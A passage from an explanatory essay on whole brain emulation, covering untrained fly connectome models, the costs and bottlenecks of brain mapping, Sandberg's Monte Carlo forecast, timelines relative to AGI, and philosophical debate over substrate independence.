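With these maps, modellers can follow a signal from the eyes or antennae to the neurons that move the legs, without inserting a ready-made walking program. Researchers can also compare the two animals; Januszewski and Jain show one neuron that has two extra branches in the male. Such comparisons are a first step towards finding out how much individual brains differ, but one male and one female aren't enough to separate the effects of sex from ordinary variation.

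The public noticed the male connectome mainly because of what people did with it online. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that by the following Monday, software engineers were showing it being trained to play Doom and Super Mario 64. Others had it playing the rhythm game Beat Saber or trading cryptocurrency.

Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most don't show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said that it had learned one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what was on the screen. In other cases, the programmers trained a flexible program to convert the network's activity into button presses, or changed the strengths of the fly's own connections until the game went well. Any ability such a system has to play Doom comes mostly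 from the training.

This is because almost any large, varied network can be useful to a program that learns how to read it. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an extreme example from another research group, which connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body through a trained program. The body walked like a fly, even though worms don't contain instructions for walking on six legs.

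### A fly model with nothing trained

Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by not training their network. They built it with 172,433 neurons from the female brain-and-cord map and kept every number from Shiu and colleagues' model, including 0.275. Before running each test, they wrote down what would count as success. They also repeated the tests on a rewired network, in which each neuron had different partners but kept the same number of connections and the same mix of excitatory and inhibitory ones. Their work is a preprint from October 2026, so other scientists have had little time to check it.

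The first test covered 15 pathways whose role in real flies is known, and seven passed. As a rough rule, a pathway passed if it supplied at least 2 per cent of the synapses onto its target.

They then put the network in a NeuroMechFly body and let it search for the sources of an odour in nine arenas with walls.

| What controlled the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| The measured wiring | 95 per cent |
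| The rewired network | 18 per cent |
| The measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 11 per cent |
| A random walk at the same speed | 7 per cent |
| A replay of earlier leg commands, from a rotated starting position and with no feedback from the senses | 2 per cent |

Eon's demonstration lacked the comparison in the first two rows, which shows that the wiring contributes something, though less than the table suggests. Minnick and colleagues wrote a fixed rule that compares the odour on the fly's left and right and turns the fly accordingly. The brain model supplies only the "valence", a single number that determines whether the fly turns towards the smell or away from it, and how sharply. The valence was 1.41 with the measured wiring and 0.11 with the rewired network. When the researchers set it to 1.44 by hand, the rewired fly reached an average of 2.55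 of the 3 sources in a test arena, compared with 0.10 before. So the experiment shows that the wiring makes the smell attractive, but not that it computes how to navigate, as Minnick and colleagues acknowledge.

The model could also learn to avoid an odour, but only after the researchers reduced the activity of its mushroom body. They first trained it by weakening certain synapses there while the fly was smelling an odour, much as dopamine does when a real fly has a bad experience. Afterwards, none of 20 virtual flies reached the source. But the same thing happened when the researchers weakened the synapses without any odour, so the flies hadn't learned to connect the odour with the bad experience. This was because the mushroom body was far too active. An odour activated 68 per cent of its main cells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in living flies, and most of them stayed active after the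 odour had gone. When the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength, a typical odour activated about 7 per cent of the cells, and the flies then avoided the source only if the odour had been present during training.

Steering went wrong for the same reason that Phantom failed in Shiu and colleagues' model. In a living fly, the neuron DNa02 turns the animal towards its own side by shortening the strides of the legs on that side. The model had no background activity, so there was no leg activity for DNa02 to reduce. Stimulating the neuron increased leg activity instead and turned the simulated fly the wrong way. Adding random background activity to every neuron mostly corrected this in the leg signals, but the effect fell just short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

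The escape reflex failed for a different reason. A large neuron called the giant fibre makes a fly jump away from an approaching object by activating a motor neuron for the legs. The connectome shows only 13 chemical synapses between the giant fibres and these motor neurons, counting both sides of the body, and that is too few to carry the signal. In a real fly, gap junctions also connect them, but the connectome doesn't show these. When Minnick and colleagues added a link on each side equivalent to about 100 synapses, the signal reached the motor neurons.

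These corrections take little computing. Each run of the model used two processor cores and 12 gigabytes of memory, about what an ordinary laptop has. But the researchers needed data from real flies to know what to correct. Biologists had found the gap junctions that the model lacked, and others had counted how many mushroom body cells respond to a smell, which showed that the model's mushroom body was too active.

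## Which input holds emulation back: computing, brain mapping or neuroscience

The fly models took little computing to run, but computers had already done a lot of work to trace most of the wiring in images of the brain. An emulation depends on a long series of steps, and faster computers help with some far more than others.

| Step | What researchers do | What faster computers can do |
|---|---|---|
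| Record | Measure neurons' activity in a living animal | Process the recordings, but not reach more neurons |
| Preserve | Fix the dead brain with chemicals | Almost nothing |
| Slice | Cut the tissue into thin sections, or swell it in a gel | Almost nothing |
| Image | Photograph the tissue through microscopes | Align and store the images |
| Trace | Follow each neuron from image to image | Most of the work |
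| Proofread | Find and correct the tracing errors | A growing share of the work |
| Fit | Adjust the model until it matches the recordings | Most of the work, if there are recordings |
| Run | Simulate the brain | All of the work |

### Steps that computers can't speed up

Chemical preparation and microscopy determine how long it takes to turn a living brain into finished images. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that imaging a human brain would take a single electron microscope about 190,000 years, so 19,000 microscopes would need ten years. More microscopes would shorten this, but the chemical preparation would still take several weeks. The scan also destroys the brain, so researchers couldn't go back and stain the tissue for another protein if they later discovered they needed to.

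Recording from living brains is even harder to scale up. Optical methods can record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons calculates that measuring every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and about 17 trillion for a human. Existing methods fall short by a factor of 700 for the mouse and 860,000 for the human.

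According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, the capacity to collect data about brains has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, recording would cover the mouse brain in about 40 years and the human brain in about 85. Computers' peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, or more than 240-fold per decade. The growth in data collection may not continue, because current optical methods reach only about a millimetre into the brain and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

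Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect researchers to map the structure of large brains long before they can record from most of the cells. Modellers will have to infer how the cells behave from their structure and molecules. How much a computer can help with this depends partly on how many kinds of neuron there are. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a proposed crash programme, describes the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's hypothesis that the human brain has only a few hundred types of cell, each with roughly the same behaviour at every synapse. If so, software might recognise a cell's type from its shape and look up how that type behaves. But one participant suspects that dozens of kinds of membrane protein affect how neurons process information, and that a scan has to measure the density of each kind across the cell. If that's right, better software couldn't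 replace the measurements.

### The cost of a wiring diagram

Tracing software mistakenly splits some neurons into several pieces and joins others that are separate. Correcting these mistakes, mostly by hand, is called proofreading. Schons reports that it takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches. At 40 hours per neuron, proofreading the mouse's 70 million neurons would occupy 1.4 million people for a year.

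Brain mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent projects on zebrafish larvae. They attribute the drop to faster electron microscopes and AI tracing, so computing is partly responsible.

But those prices are for small neurons. In rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron, according to Schons. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, the full cost would have to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse brain and one cent per neuron for a human brain.

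In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds research, estimated what a complete map of the mouse brain would take. Schons gives the main figures:

- **Imaging:** $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years.
- **Proofreading:** $7 billion to $21 billion.
- **Total time:** up to 17 years.

Proofreading thus made up at least 96 per cent of the combined cost. The estimate works out at $100 to $300 per neuron, well below Schons's figure of $1,000 for rodents, so even the figures for this much-studied step are rough.

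PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, may change this calculation. It learned what real neurons look like from thousands of human-checked examples, and it rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost about $90 million to $260 million, roughly the same as imaging.

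Two other advances come mainly from chemistry and biology. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel like the absorbent material in nappies. Light microscopes normally can't distinguish details smaller than about 200 nanometres, but if the tissue is 20 times larger in each direction, they can show details that were originally 10 nanometres across. Researchers can also stain the expanded tissue to show particular proteins, which an ordinary electron microscope scan can't do.

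The non-profit E11 Bio is developing a way to label each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which works like a barcode. Twenty proteins, each either present or absent, give about a million combinations. Software can then match two pieces of a neuron by their barcodes even where it could not trace the fibre between them.

Schons thinks these three advances could make it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet. A programme at the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028.

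Schons multiplies by 1,000 to estimate the cost of mapping a human brain, and gets about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one. The AI transition memo gives a similar figure for scanning with electron microscopes but suggests that expansion microscopy could reduce this to around $4 billion. That would depend on combining the best existing tissue preparation with much faster microscopes, which so far haven't had enough resolution for this work.

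### How much time a faster computer saves

Suppose that computing accounts for 30 per cent of the time a mapping project takes (an invented figure), and that the steps happen one after another. Computers ten times faster would reduce that 30 per cent to 3, but the other 70 per cent would take as long as before. The project would take 73 per cent of its original time, so it would finish only about 1.4 times as fast. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is:

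speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If computing takes up 30% of the time spent on an emulation project, even an infinitely fast computer would make the project only 1.43 times as fast.

The best reply is that p and the other shares change. When computing becomes cheap, researchers can use methods that were too expensive before, and some of these replace human labour. Suppose the same invented project spends another 50 per cent of its time on proofreading and 20 per cent on laboratory work. If faster computers also make it practical to run a program that cuts proofreading time 80-fold, the project takes about 24 per cent of its original time and finishes more than four times as fast.

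This reply is right about the history of brain mapping. The laboratory that mapped the worm's nervous system gave up assembling the wiring diagram by computer because its machines were too slow, but later projects used software for most of the tracing. A forecast that assumed mapping would always use the methods of 1986 would have badly underestimated what computers could contribute.

But faster computers help less once computers have taken over the work they can do. In the invented project, laboratory work takes up about 85 per cent of the remaining time, so making the computers another ten times faster would shorten that time by only 13 per cent. PATHFINDER also depended on earlier human work, because it needed examples that people had proofread.

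Computing might eventually replace some of the laboratory work too. An emulation that learns needs rules for how synapses change over hours and days. One way to find these rules is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine the molecules inside. Nobody knows how many such measurements would be enough, but the AI transition memo estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

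The alternative is to simulate the molecules in part of a synapse. A simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an experimental one. But a simulation shows every molecule at every moment, whereas the experiment destroys the cell and shows only its final state. The memo's rough guess is that one simulation might be worth 10 to 100 experiments. By that guess, simulation is 10 to 1,000 times as expensive for the same information.

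If computing became that much cheaper, or someone found a more efficient way to simulate molecules, researchers might switch to simulation for much of this work. They would still need accurate figures for how the molecules react, and they would have to check the results against living neurons. These numbers are very rough, but such simulations are the best opportunity for faster computers to help with the neuroscience itself.

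### What Sandberg expected in 2014

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation seemed achievable "by extrapolations of current technology". They expected ordinary commercial progress to improve computers, but thought that automated scanning and working out neurons' properties from the scans would need a special effort. The 2025 summary puts much more emphasis on the need for data, saying that the main barrier to better models is "not hardware or algorithms" but a shortage of good experimental data. The summary also encourages funders to pay for more data collection, so it isn't disinterested, but the failures of the worm and fly models support its conclusion.

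Between the two reports, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate which technology would arrive last. A Monte Carlo model handles uncertainty by choosing random values for the unknowns, calculating the result, and repeating this many times. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs worked as follows:

1. Choose the level of detail that an emulation needs, centred on the electrical state of each neuron's parts (level 5 on the roadmap's scale), and calculate the computing power required.
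2. Choose a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Choose a future path for the price of computing, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of past data. The date when the budget buys enough power is the hardware date.
4. Choose when serious work on scanning starts, within the next 30 years, and how long it takes. The average is about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10.
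5. Choose how long neuroscientists take to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation arrives when all three technologies are ready:

arrival date = the latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

If a run gives 2050 for hardware, 2035 for scanning and 2060 for neuroscience, emulation arrives in 2060. Faster progress in computing could bring the hardware date forward to 2040, but emulation would still arrive in 2060. The model therefore estimates how often faster computers would bring emulation forward, as well as when it might arrive.

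Half of the successful runs had produced an emulation by 2064, and 2.4 per cent had done so by 2040. Sandberg then repeated the runs with a different set of historical computer prices.

| Result | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival date, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Hardware arrives last | 56 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Scanning arrives last | 8 per cent | 17 per cent |
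| Neuroscience arrives last | 35 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Hardware never becomes good enough | 20 per cent | 51 per cent |

The median date moved by only five years, but the most common bottleneck changed from hardware to neuroscience. So the model can't really show which input will hold emulation back, and Sandberg warns that the shares depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Estimates of future computing power are also extremely uncertain. With the first dataset, the 90 per cent range for how much computing power a dollar would buy in 2100 covers 37 orders of magnitude. Sandberg says the predictions are mostly a way of combining his own guesses.

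Several of those guesses now look wrong. The model leaves out memory because Sandberg thought that computers would very probably have enough storage many years before they had enough processing power. For the simplest models of a human brain, computers had enough processing power first. The model also puts no limit on the cost of scanning, yet Schons estimates that the first human wiring diagram would cost 100 times the model's largest budget for computers.

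The model gives no separate date for recording living brains, although this is now one of the scarcest inputs. It assumes that serious work on scanning starts at some point in the 30 years from 2014. If the possible starting dates are spread evenly over that period, about 40 per cent of them have already passed, and nobody has begun an industrial effort to scan a human brain. According to the 2025 summary, everyone working specifically on brain emulation could fit in a single workshop room.

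Two other changes, however, make it less likely that hardware will come last. PATHFINDER now uses computing to speed up brain mapping, but the model doesn't allow computing to speed up scanning or neuroscience. And $1 billion no longer looks like a sensible upper limit for a hardware budget when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

### Three orders of arrival

The order in which the technologies arrive also affects how much warning people get and how gradually emulations spread. If computing comes last, researchers will already have a good scan and a working theory but no machine large enough to run them. Emulations of smaller animals would come first and give people some warning. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. On a fixed budget, closing that gap would take about 13 years at the rate that peak arithmetic speed has grown, or 30 at the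 rate for memory bandwidth. The first human emulation would also be expensive. In Sandberg's model, its hardware costs between $1 million and $1 billion in these cases, so emulations would spread gradually as prices fell.

If neuroscience comes last, the scans and computers could be ready for years while nobody knows how to turn a scan into a working model. A breakthrough might then come suddenly, after most people had stopped paying attention to a field that seemed stuck. By that time, computers might be powerful enough to run many emulations at once, or a few at very high speed. If the price of computing halves every two years, and the missing theory arrives 20 years after the first affordable computer that could run an emulation, the money that would once have paid for running one emulation would pay for about 1,000.

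If scanning technology arrives late, there could be just as much spare computing power, but good scans might remain scarce. Many emulations could then be copies of the same few people and would share their abilities and faults.

In a 2010 paper on AI, *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*, Carl Shulman and Sandberg argued that if software is the last thing missing for human-level AI, the first such program might arrive when there is already enough hardware to run a very large number of copies. Bostrom calls this spare capacity a "hardware overhang" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An emulation would also be software, so the same argument applies.

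The size of the overhang is very uncertain. When scanning or neuroscience comes last in Sandberg's model, the most common result is that $1 million runs fewer than 1,000 emulations, but a quarter of cases reach several billion. He is unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases, which depend on computing becoming extremely cheap. The model also leaves out the cost of electricity.

Current hardware suggests a smaller overhang. The AI transition memo estimates that running a fairly simple human emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 modern AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Chips already exist in those numbers, so computing is unlikely to be the last input to arrive if a model that simple is good enough, but it could be if emulation needs the chemistry inside each cell. If the price fell a hundredfold over the next 20 years, roughly matching the past growth in memory bandwidth,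 the simple emulation would cost a few hundred dollars an hour, which is cheap enough to run many of them but not billions.

### Whether AI arrives first

Faster computers probably speed up the development of advanced AI more than that of emulation. Language models suit modern chips better than emulations do, and they learn mostly from existing text, whereas an emulation needs measurements that take years of laboratory work.

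Schons's optimistic estimate is that the first convincing mouse emulation will arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. This depends on a model of a smaller brain succeeding first. It also requires mapping to become much cheaper, since he puts the first human wiring diagram at $100 billion. He allows another ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. He expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, not a copy of one person. The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a much later median date for a human emulation, 2125.

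The AI transition memo compares dates like these with forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, so emulation would almost certainly come later. AGI forecasts vary widely, but emulation would come first only if AI progress slowed sharply or emulation research sped up.

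AGI could then speed up emulation by taking over the tracing, the proofreading and much of the planning. The memo estimates how long the remaining work would take with a very capable AI and around $10 billion of equipment:

1. Learning how neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months, because neurons grown in a dish need 1 to 3 months to mature before each round of experiments.
2. Scanning and emulating at least one mouse, and checking its behaviour, would take 2 to 4 months.
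3. Preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

Together, these steps take 7 to 20 months, with little allowance for things going wrong. The memo gives six months as the very optimistic limit, and its summary says that emulation would probably take several years after AGI. The longer estimate seems more realistic. For example, to check that an emulated mouse still learns and behaves normally after a year, researchers need data from real mice over a similar period.

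Schons also doubts that AI would speed up the whole process, because emulation has dozens of interdependent steps and many involve handling tissue. This is the same bottleneck argument, applied to AI instead of faster computers. The strongest objection is that a very advanced AI might invent a completely different way to scan brains. Schons considers this unlikely because the scan must extract petabytes of detail from structures about 15 nanometres across, but admits to not having looked into this very thoroughly.

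Emulation research could also speed up AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that it's much easier to learn something from the brain that improves AI than to finish an emulation. On this view, solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be quite bad, because AI developers could use the results long before an emulated person could help to make AI safe. A commenter on the post mostly agrees but thinks that mapping the connections in whole brains would do more good than harm.

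The memo gives a much lower estimate of this danger. It assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3 per cent of progress in AI, and that an extra $100 million for emulation would equal about 7 per cent of a year's funding for relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives a 0.2 per cent speed-up in AI progress, which would bring AGI forward by less than a day for each year until it arrives.

The disagreement is mainly about whether progress comes in small steps or occasional breakthroughs. The memo also considers a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscience produces a discovery that advances AI by five years. With the same funding share, the expected effect rises to between two and three days a year. But in that case most projects would contribute nothing and one might advance AI by years, which is the possibility that worries the critics. Few of the main AI advances of the past 15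 years came from neuroscience, which gives the memo some support.

If AI arrives first, one of the main economic reasons for building emulations may disappear. Belkin (2026), in *Lena, or the road not taken*, points out that AI already does many of the jobs that fiction gave to uploaded people, such as translation and programming. He thinks there will probably never be much demand for simulated human brains as workers. The memo's figures support him for the near future. Even if an emulation ran at up to five times normal speed, an hour of its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's.

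Faster computers could therefore reduce the commercial incentive to build emulations, even while making them cheaper to run. Funding would then have to come from people who wanted something ordinary AI couldn't provide, such as a realistic model for studying brain disease or a copy of a particular person.

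## Substrate independence: whether other materials can do what neurons do

An emulation can serve as a model of disease or a copy of a person only if a computer can do what neurons do. Premise 5 assumes that it can, because the same organisation in another material should give the same result. People who argue about this have at least four different results in mind:

1. The other material produces the same behaviour as the brain.
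2. It also thinks as the brain does, for example when it remembers, reasons or decides.
3. It has the same conscious experience.
4. It is the same person.

A machine might talk exactly like someone without any reasoning behind the words, and a perfect copy of someone's thoughts and feelings might still be a different person. Behaviour and thinking are the easiest to test, and reproducing them is enough for many practical purposes.

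### Functionalism and multiple realizability

In the 1950s, philosophers such as J. J. C. Smart proposed that sensations are simply brain processes, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. Hilary Putnam rejected this in 1967, proposing instead that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism" (quoted in Polger and Shapiro, 2023, *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*). On this view, called functionalism, a state is pain because of its causal role. Injury causes it, and it causes distress and attempts to escape.

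Putnam borrowed his version from computing. He described a creature by a table that lists the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of internal state and sensory input. For example, a burn might move a calm creature into pain with probability 0.95, and a creature in pain might pull away with probability 0.9. Neurons don't appear in the table, so a machine that followed it would have the same states.

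Multiple realizability is the thesis that very different physical systems can have the same mental state. Pain is the usual example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. If mammals and molluscs can both feel pain despite having quite different brains, then pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state. In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended the argument to sciences other than psychology. Economists have laws about money, for instance, although coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's computer have no interesting physical property in common.

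Even if Putnam and Fodor are right, it doesn't follow that silicon can do what neurons do. Molluscs and mammals both have neurons, ion channels and chemical synapses, so a squid's pain is weak evidence that a computer could feel pain.

In a 2016 book, Polger and Shapiro doubted that the examples show even this much. They argued that multiple realization requires two systems to do relevantly the same thing in relevantly different ways. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one don't qualify, because they pull corks in the same way. Human and octopus eyes are a harder case. Both focus an image on a retina with a lens, so to that extent they work alike. But most octopuses have only one type of light-sensitive pigment and probably don't see colour as people do, so where the eyes work differently, they also do somewhat different things.

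William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers tend to describe pain in broad terms and brains in fine detail, which makes one mental state seem to belong to many kinds of brain. Human and octopus brains have a lot in common if they are described as broadly as pain usually is, and the two species' pain probably differs if it is described in as much detail as their brains.

These objections weaken the case against identifying mental states with brain states, but they weaken the case for emulation much less. If silicon differs from living tissue only as steel differs from aluminium, a silicon brain isn't an example of multiple realization by Polger and Shapiro's standard, but it still works as a copy. Changing the material is a problem for emulation only if it always changes what the system does.

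### What it takes to run the same computation

Polger and Shapiro find several gaps in the reasoning that leads many people to find premise 5 obvious, namely that brains compute and that a computation can run on anything. Scientists can describe digestion as a function that turns undigested food into digested food, but that doesn't make the stomach a computer. People also confuse two senses of "abstract". A mathematical object such as a Turing machine is abstract because it isn't a physical thing, whereas a scientific description is abstract if it leaves out details. A physicist's account of a ball rolling down a slope may leave out what the ball is made of, but that doesn't show that a ball of water would roll.

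The argument also needs an account of when a physical system implements, or runs, a computation. On the simplest account, it does so if someone can match its physical states to the computation's states in the same order. Putnam used this account in 1988 to argue against his own earlier theory. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B while a rock in the sun warms from 20.1 to 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees. If you label the first and third temperatures A and the other two B, the rock has run the program on this account. With enough labels, it has also run an emulation of your brain, so the claim that silicon could do the same becomes trivial.

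Schweizer's *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* defends the simple account and accepts that whether something implements a computation depends on how an observer chooses to describe it. Chalmers replied to Putnam in 1996 that a system implements a computation only if, for every state and every possible input, the input would cause the right next state. The labels on the rock cover only what actually happened. If pressing a key would have sent the program into state C, nothing you could do to the rock would have the matching effect.

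Chalmers also required separate parts of the computation's state to match separate parts of the physical system. A model of 1,000 neurons, each on or off, has 2<sup>1000</sup> (about 10<sup>301</sup>) possible states. To implement it, the rock would need 1,000 parts that affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons. A computer running the model has such parts, because it stores a value for each neuron, and changing one value changes the others as the model's rules require. A programmer can check this by altering a stored value and running the program again. So if implementing a computation requires these causal relations, Putnam's argument doesn't make emulation trivial.

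The same requirement separates thinking from behaving as if one thought. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar retells a thought experiment about "Blockhead", a body controlled by an enormous set of spreadsheets. At each moment, a computer looks up the body's sensory state, sends out the movement listed beside it, and opens the spreadsheet listed as next. The body behaves exactly as it would have with its original brain.

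Most functionalists deny that Blockhead, an imagined machine that looks up every response in a table, thinks, because its internal organisation is nothing like a brain's. Pelczar disagrees and argues that the relation between inputs and outputs is enough for thinking. Nobody could build Blockhead. If the table distinguished only 100 possible sensory states each second, and each response could depend on everything that had happened so far, it would need 10<sup>120</sup> entries to cover one minute, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Any machine that copies a person's behaviour for long must therefore compute its responses in some more compact way, though not necessarily the way the brain does. An emulation meets both criteria for thinking, because by definition it reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs.

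Some critics would still say that a digital computer only simulates thinking, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, whose states match the mathematics of a model, from a duplicate, which also has the physical properties and causal processes that the model describes. A digital emulation stores a number that represents a neuron's voltage, while a duplicate has an actual voltage. In 1991, Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas built an early example of a duplicate, a silicon circuit whose spikes resembled those of a cortical neuron.

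A computer that simulates rain gets nothing wet, but one that simulates an abacus gets real sums right. Whether a simulated brain would really think depends on whether thinking is more like rain or more like arithmetic. Much of what people want from thinking, such as answers, plans and chess moves, is equally usable in any form. But Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, warns that this shows only that the results of thinking don't depend on the material. We can read a chess move from a screen or hear it from a loudspeaker because we know how to translate it, but that doesn't show which materials could carry out the process that chose the move.

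### What a replacement neuron would have to do

Those who raise the biological objections mostly accept functionalism. They claim that neurons do so much, in such detail, that few other materials could do the same. Pelczar contrasts this with Ned Block's view that biology contributes something essential to minds, or at least to consciousness, beyond any function it performs.

Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, starts from the chemistry that keeps cells alive, which takes place in water at the scale of nanometres. At that scale, water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and cells work by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Godfrey-Smith argues that a brain's information processing is closely tied to this activity, so a machine without metabolism can share only the brain's coarse features. He accepts that such a machine could really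 learn and perceive, though it would do so differently in detail. If surgeons replaced a brain's neurons with electronics one by one, he argues, the person's behaviour would increasingly change.

One of his examples is that living tissue changes slightly whenever it operates. Engineers design computers to avoid such changes except where a program requires them. An emulation's program could include these changes, but only if researchers knew what they were. He also mentions differences in timing and in how a behaviour varies from one occasion to the next. Small differences of this sort would meet the roadmap's softer standard, unless they built up over time.

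Cao makes the objection more specific by listing what neurons do beyond the usual picture of adding up inputs and either spiking or not. They respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through cell membranes without a synapse. They exchange signals with astrocytes, a type of glial cell that in fruit flies can directly control behaviours such as the startle response. They also change their own sensitivity as they work, which counts as part of their output because it affects how they respond later.

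Metabolism and signalling also use some of the same molecules. Cells store energy in ATP, but neurons and astrocytes also release ATP as a signal. It breaks down into adenosine, which generally makes neurons less active. An electronic replacement wouldn't need ATP for energy, but it would still have to make or release it because the living cells around it respond to the signal. A replacement that had all the right sensors, released all the right chemicals and grew new branches would start to resemble a neuron.

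This is a strong argument against replacing a living brain's neurons with simple chips. It is weaker against emulating the whole brain in software, because simulated neurons interact only with other simulated neurons. The software can track the amount of nitric oxide at each place as a number instead of producing the gas.

Those numbers take computing power, and Cao points out that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a great deal of it. But that kind of simulation follows individual atoms. The roadmap's estimate for modelling each cell's metabolism, mainly through chemical concentrations, is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, about 6 million times what El Capitan supplies. At the past growth rate of peak arithmetic speed, closing that gap would take about 28 years, and memory and communication would probably take longer. So the objection is a reason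 to expect emulation to need a lot of computing power, but it doesn't show that silicon can't do what neurons do.

It is also unclear how much of the chemistry an emulation must get right. Caffeine works mainly by blocking adenosine receptors, and people who drink coffee still think recognisably like themselves. This suggests that the brain tolerates fairly large changes in some of its signals, though it doesn't mean an emulation could leave adenosine out. Cao is also agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing narrow abilities under restricted conditions. Cao's doubts are about reproducing everything a brain does in ordinary life.

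### Energy and "mortal computation"

Another objection is that silicon could do the computation in principle but would use too much energy. According to Chirimuuta's *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that even if thinking is computation, the energy required may make it infeasible to run the same computation in anything but neurons.

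Chirimuuta turns this into a test. A system is "practically medium independent" if it has a formal description that meets two conditions:

1. People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for everything researchers have found that the system can do.

Ordinary artificial neural networks meet the first condition but not the second, because they leave out all the chemistry. A description of every molecule might meet the second but not the first.

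Chirimuuta expects the brain to fail the test. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution should have favoured the kind of signalling that gets the most out of living cells. If a simple description could safely ignore a physical detail, the brain would be missing a chance to use that detail to carry information. For example, if you signal with your arm using only "up" and "down", each signal carries one bit. If your friend can distinguish 16 angles, each signal carries four bits, but this code depends on how an arm moves, so it would be hard to transfer to a candle or a shoe.

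Chirimuuta's argument explains well why brains lack the neat separation between program and hardware that engineers give computers, but it is less convincing as evidence that other materials can't match the result. A slide rule multiplies using the lengths of its parts, and an electronic calculator can't use that method but still finds the product. Similarly, silicon may be able to do what an energy-saving mechanism in the brain does, only using more energy. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail matters, and cites a 2018 comparison in which a very simple model of cortex did surprisingly well against a detailed one.

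An emulation's extra energy use would not necessarily make it impractical. A machine drawing 20 megawatts would use about a million times as much power as a brain. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2,000 an hour. That is too expensive for emulations doing office work, but a government could afford it for a research project. An emulation that needed a million times that much power would use several times as much electricity as the whole world does now.

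Companies can run the same program on a million computers because engineers make every chip behave in the same precise way, which takes energy. In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, suggested that cheaper analogue chips could differ from one another, and that each could learn to use its own peculiarities. What a chip had learned would be useless on any other chip and would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton called this "mortal computation".

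In brains too, a synapse's strength probably has the right effect only because of the particular ion channels and branches of the receiving neuron. *Is the mind a program?* argues that evolution naturally produces this kind of dependence, because new mechanisms reuse whatever is already there. If so, copying someone's synaptic strengths onto standard model neurons would be like loading what one of Hinton's chips had learned onto another chip.

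Researchers could get around this in two ways. They could train one chip to imitate another's answers, but the result would be a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary. Or they could measure each chip's peculiarities and include them in a digital model, which would be an emulation. Mortal computation doesn't rule this out, but a scan would have to capture the properties of individual neurons as well as their connections, which mainly adds to the difficulty of premise 3.

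### Experiments that replace living parts

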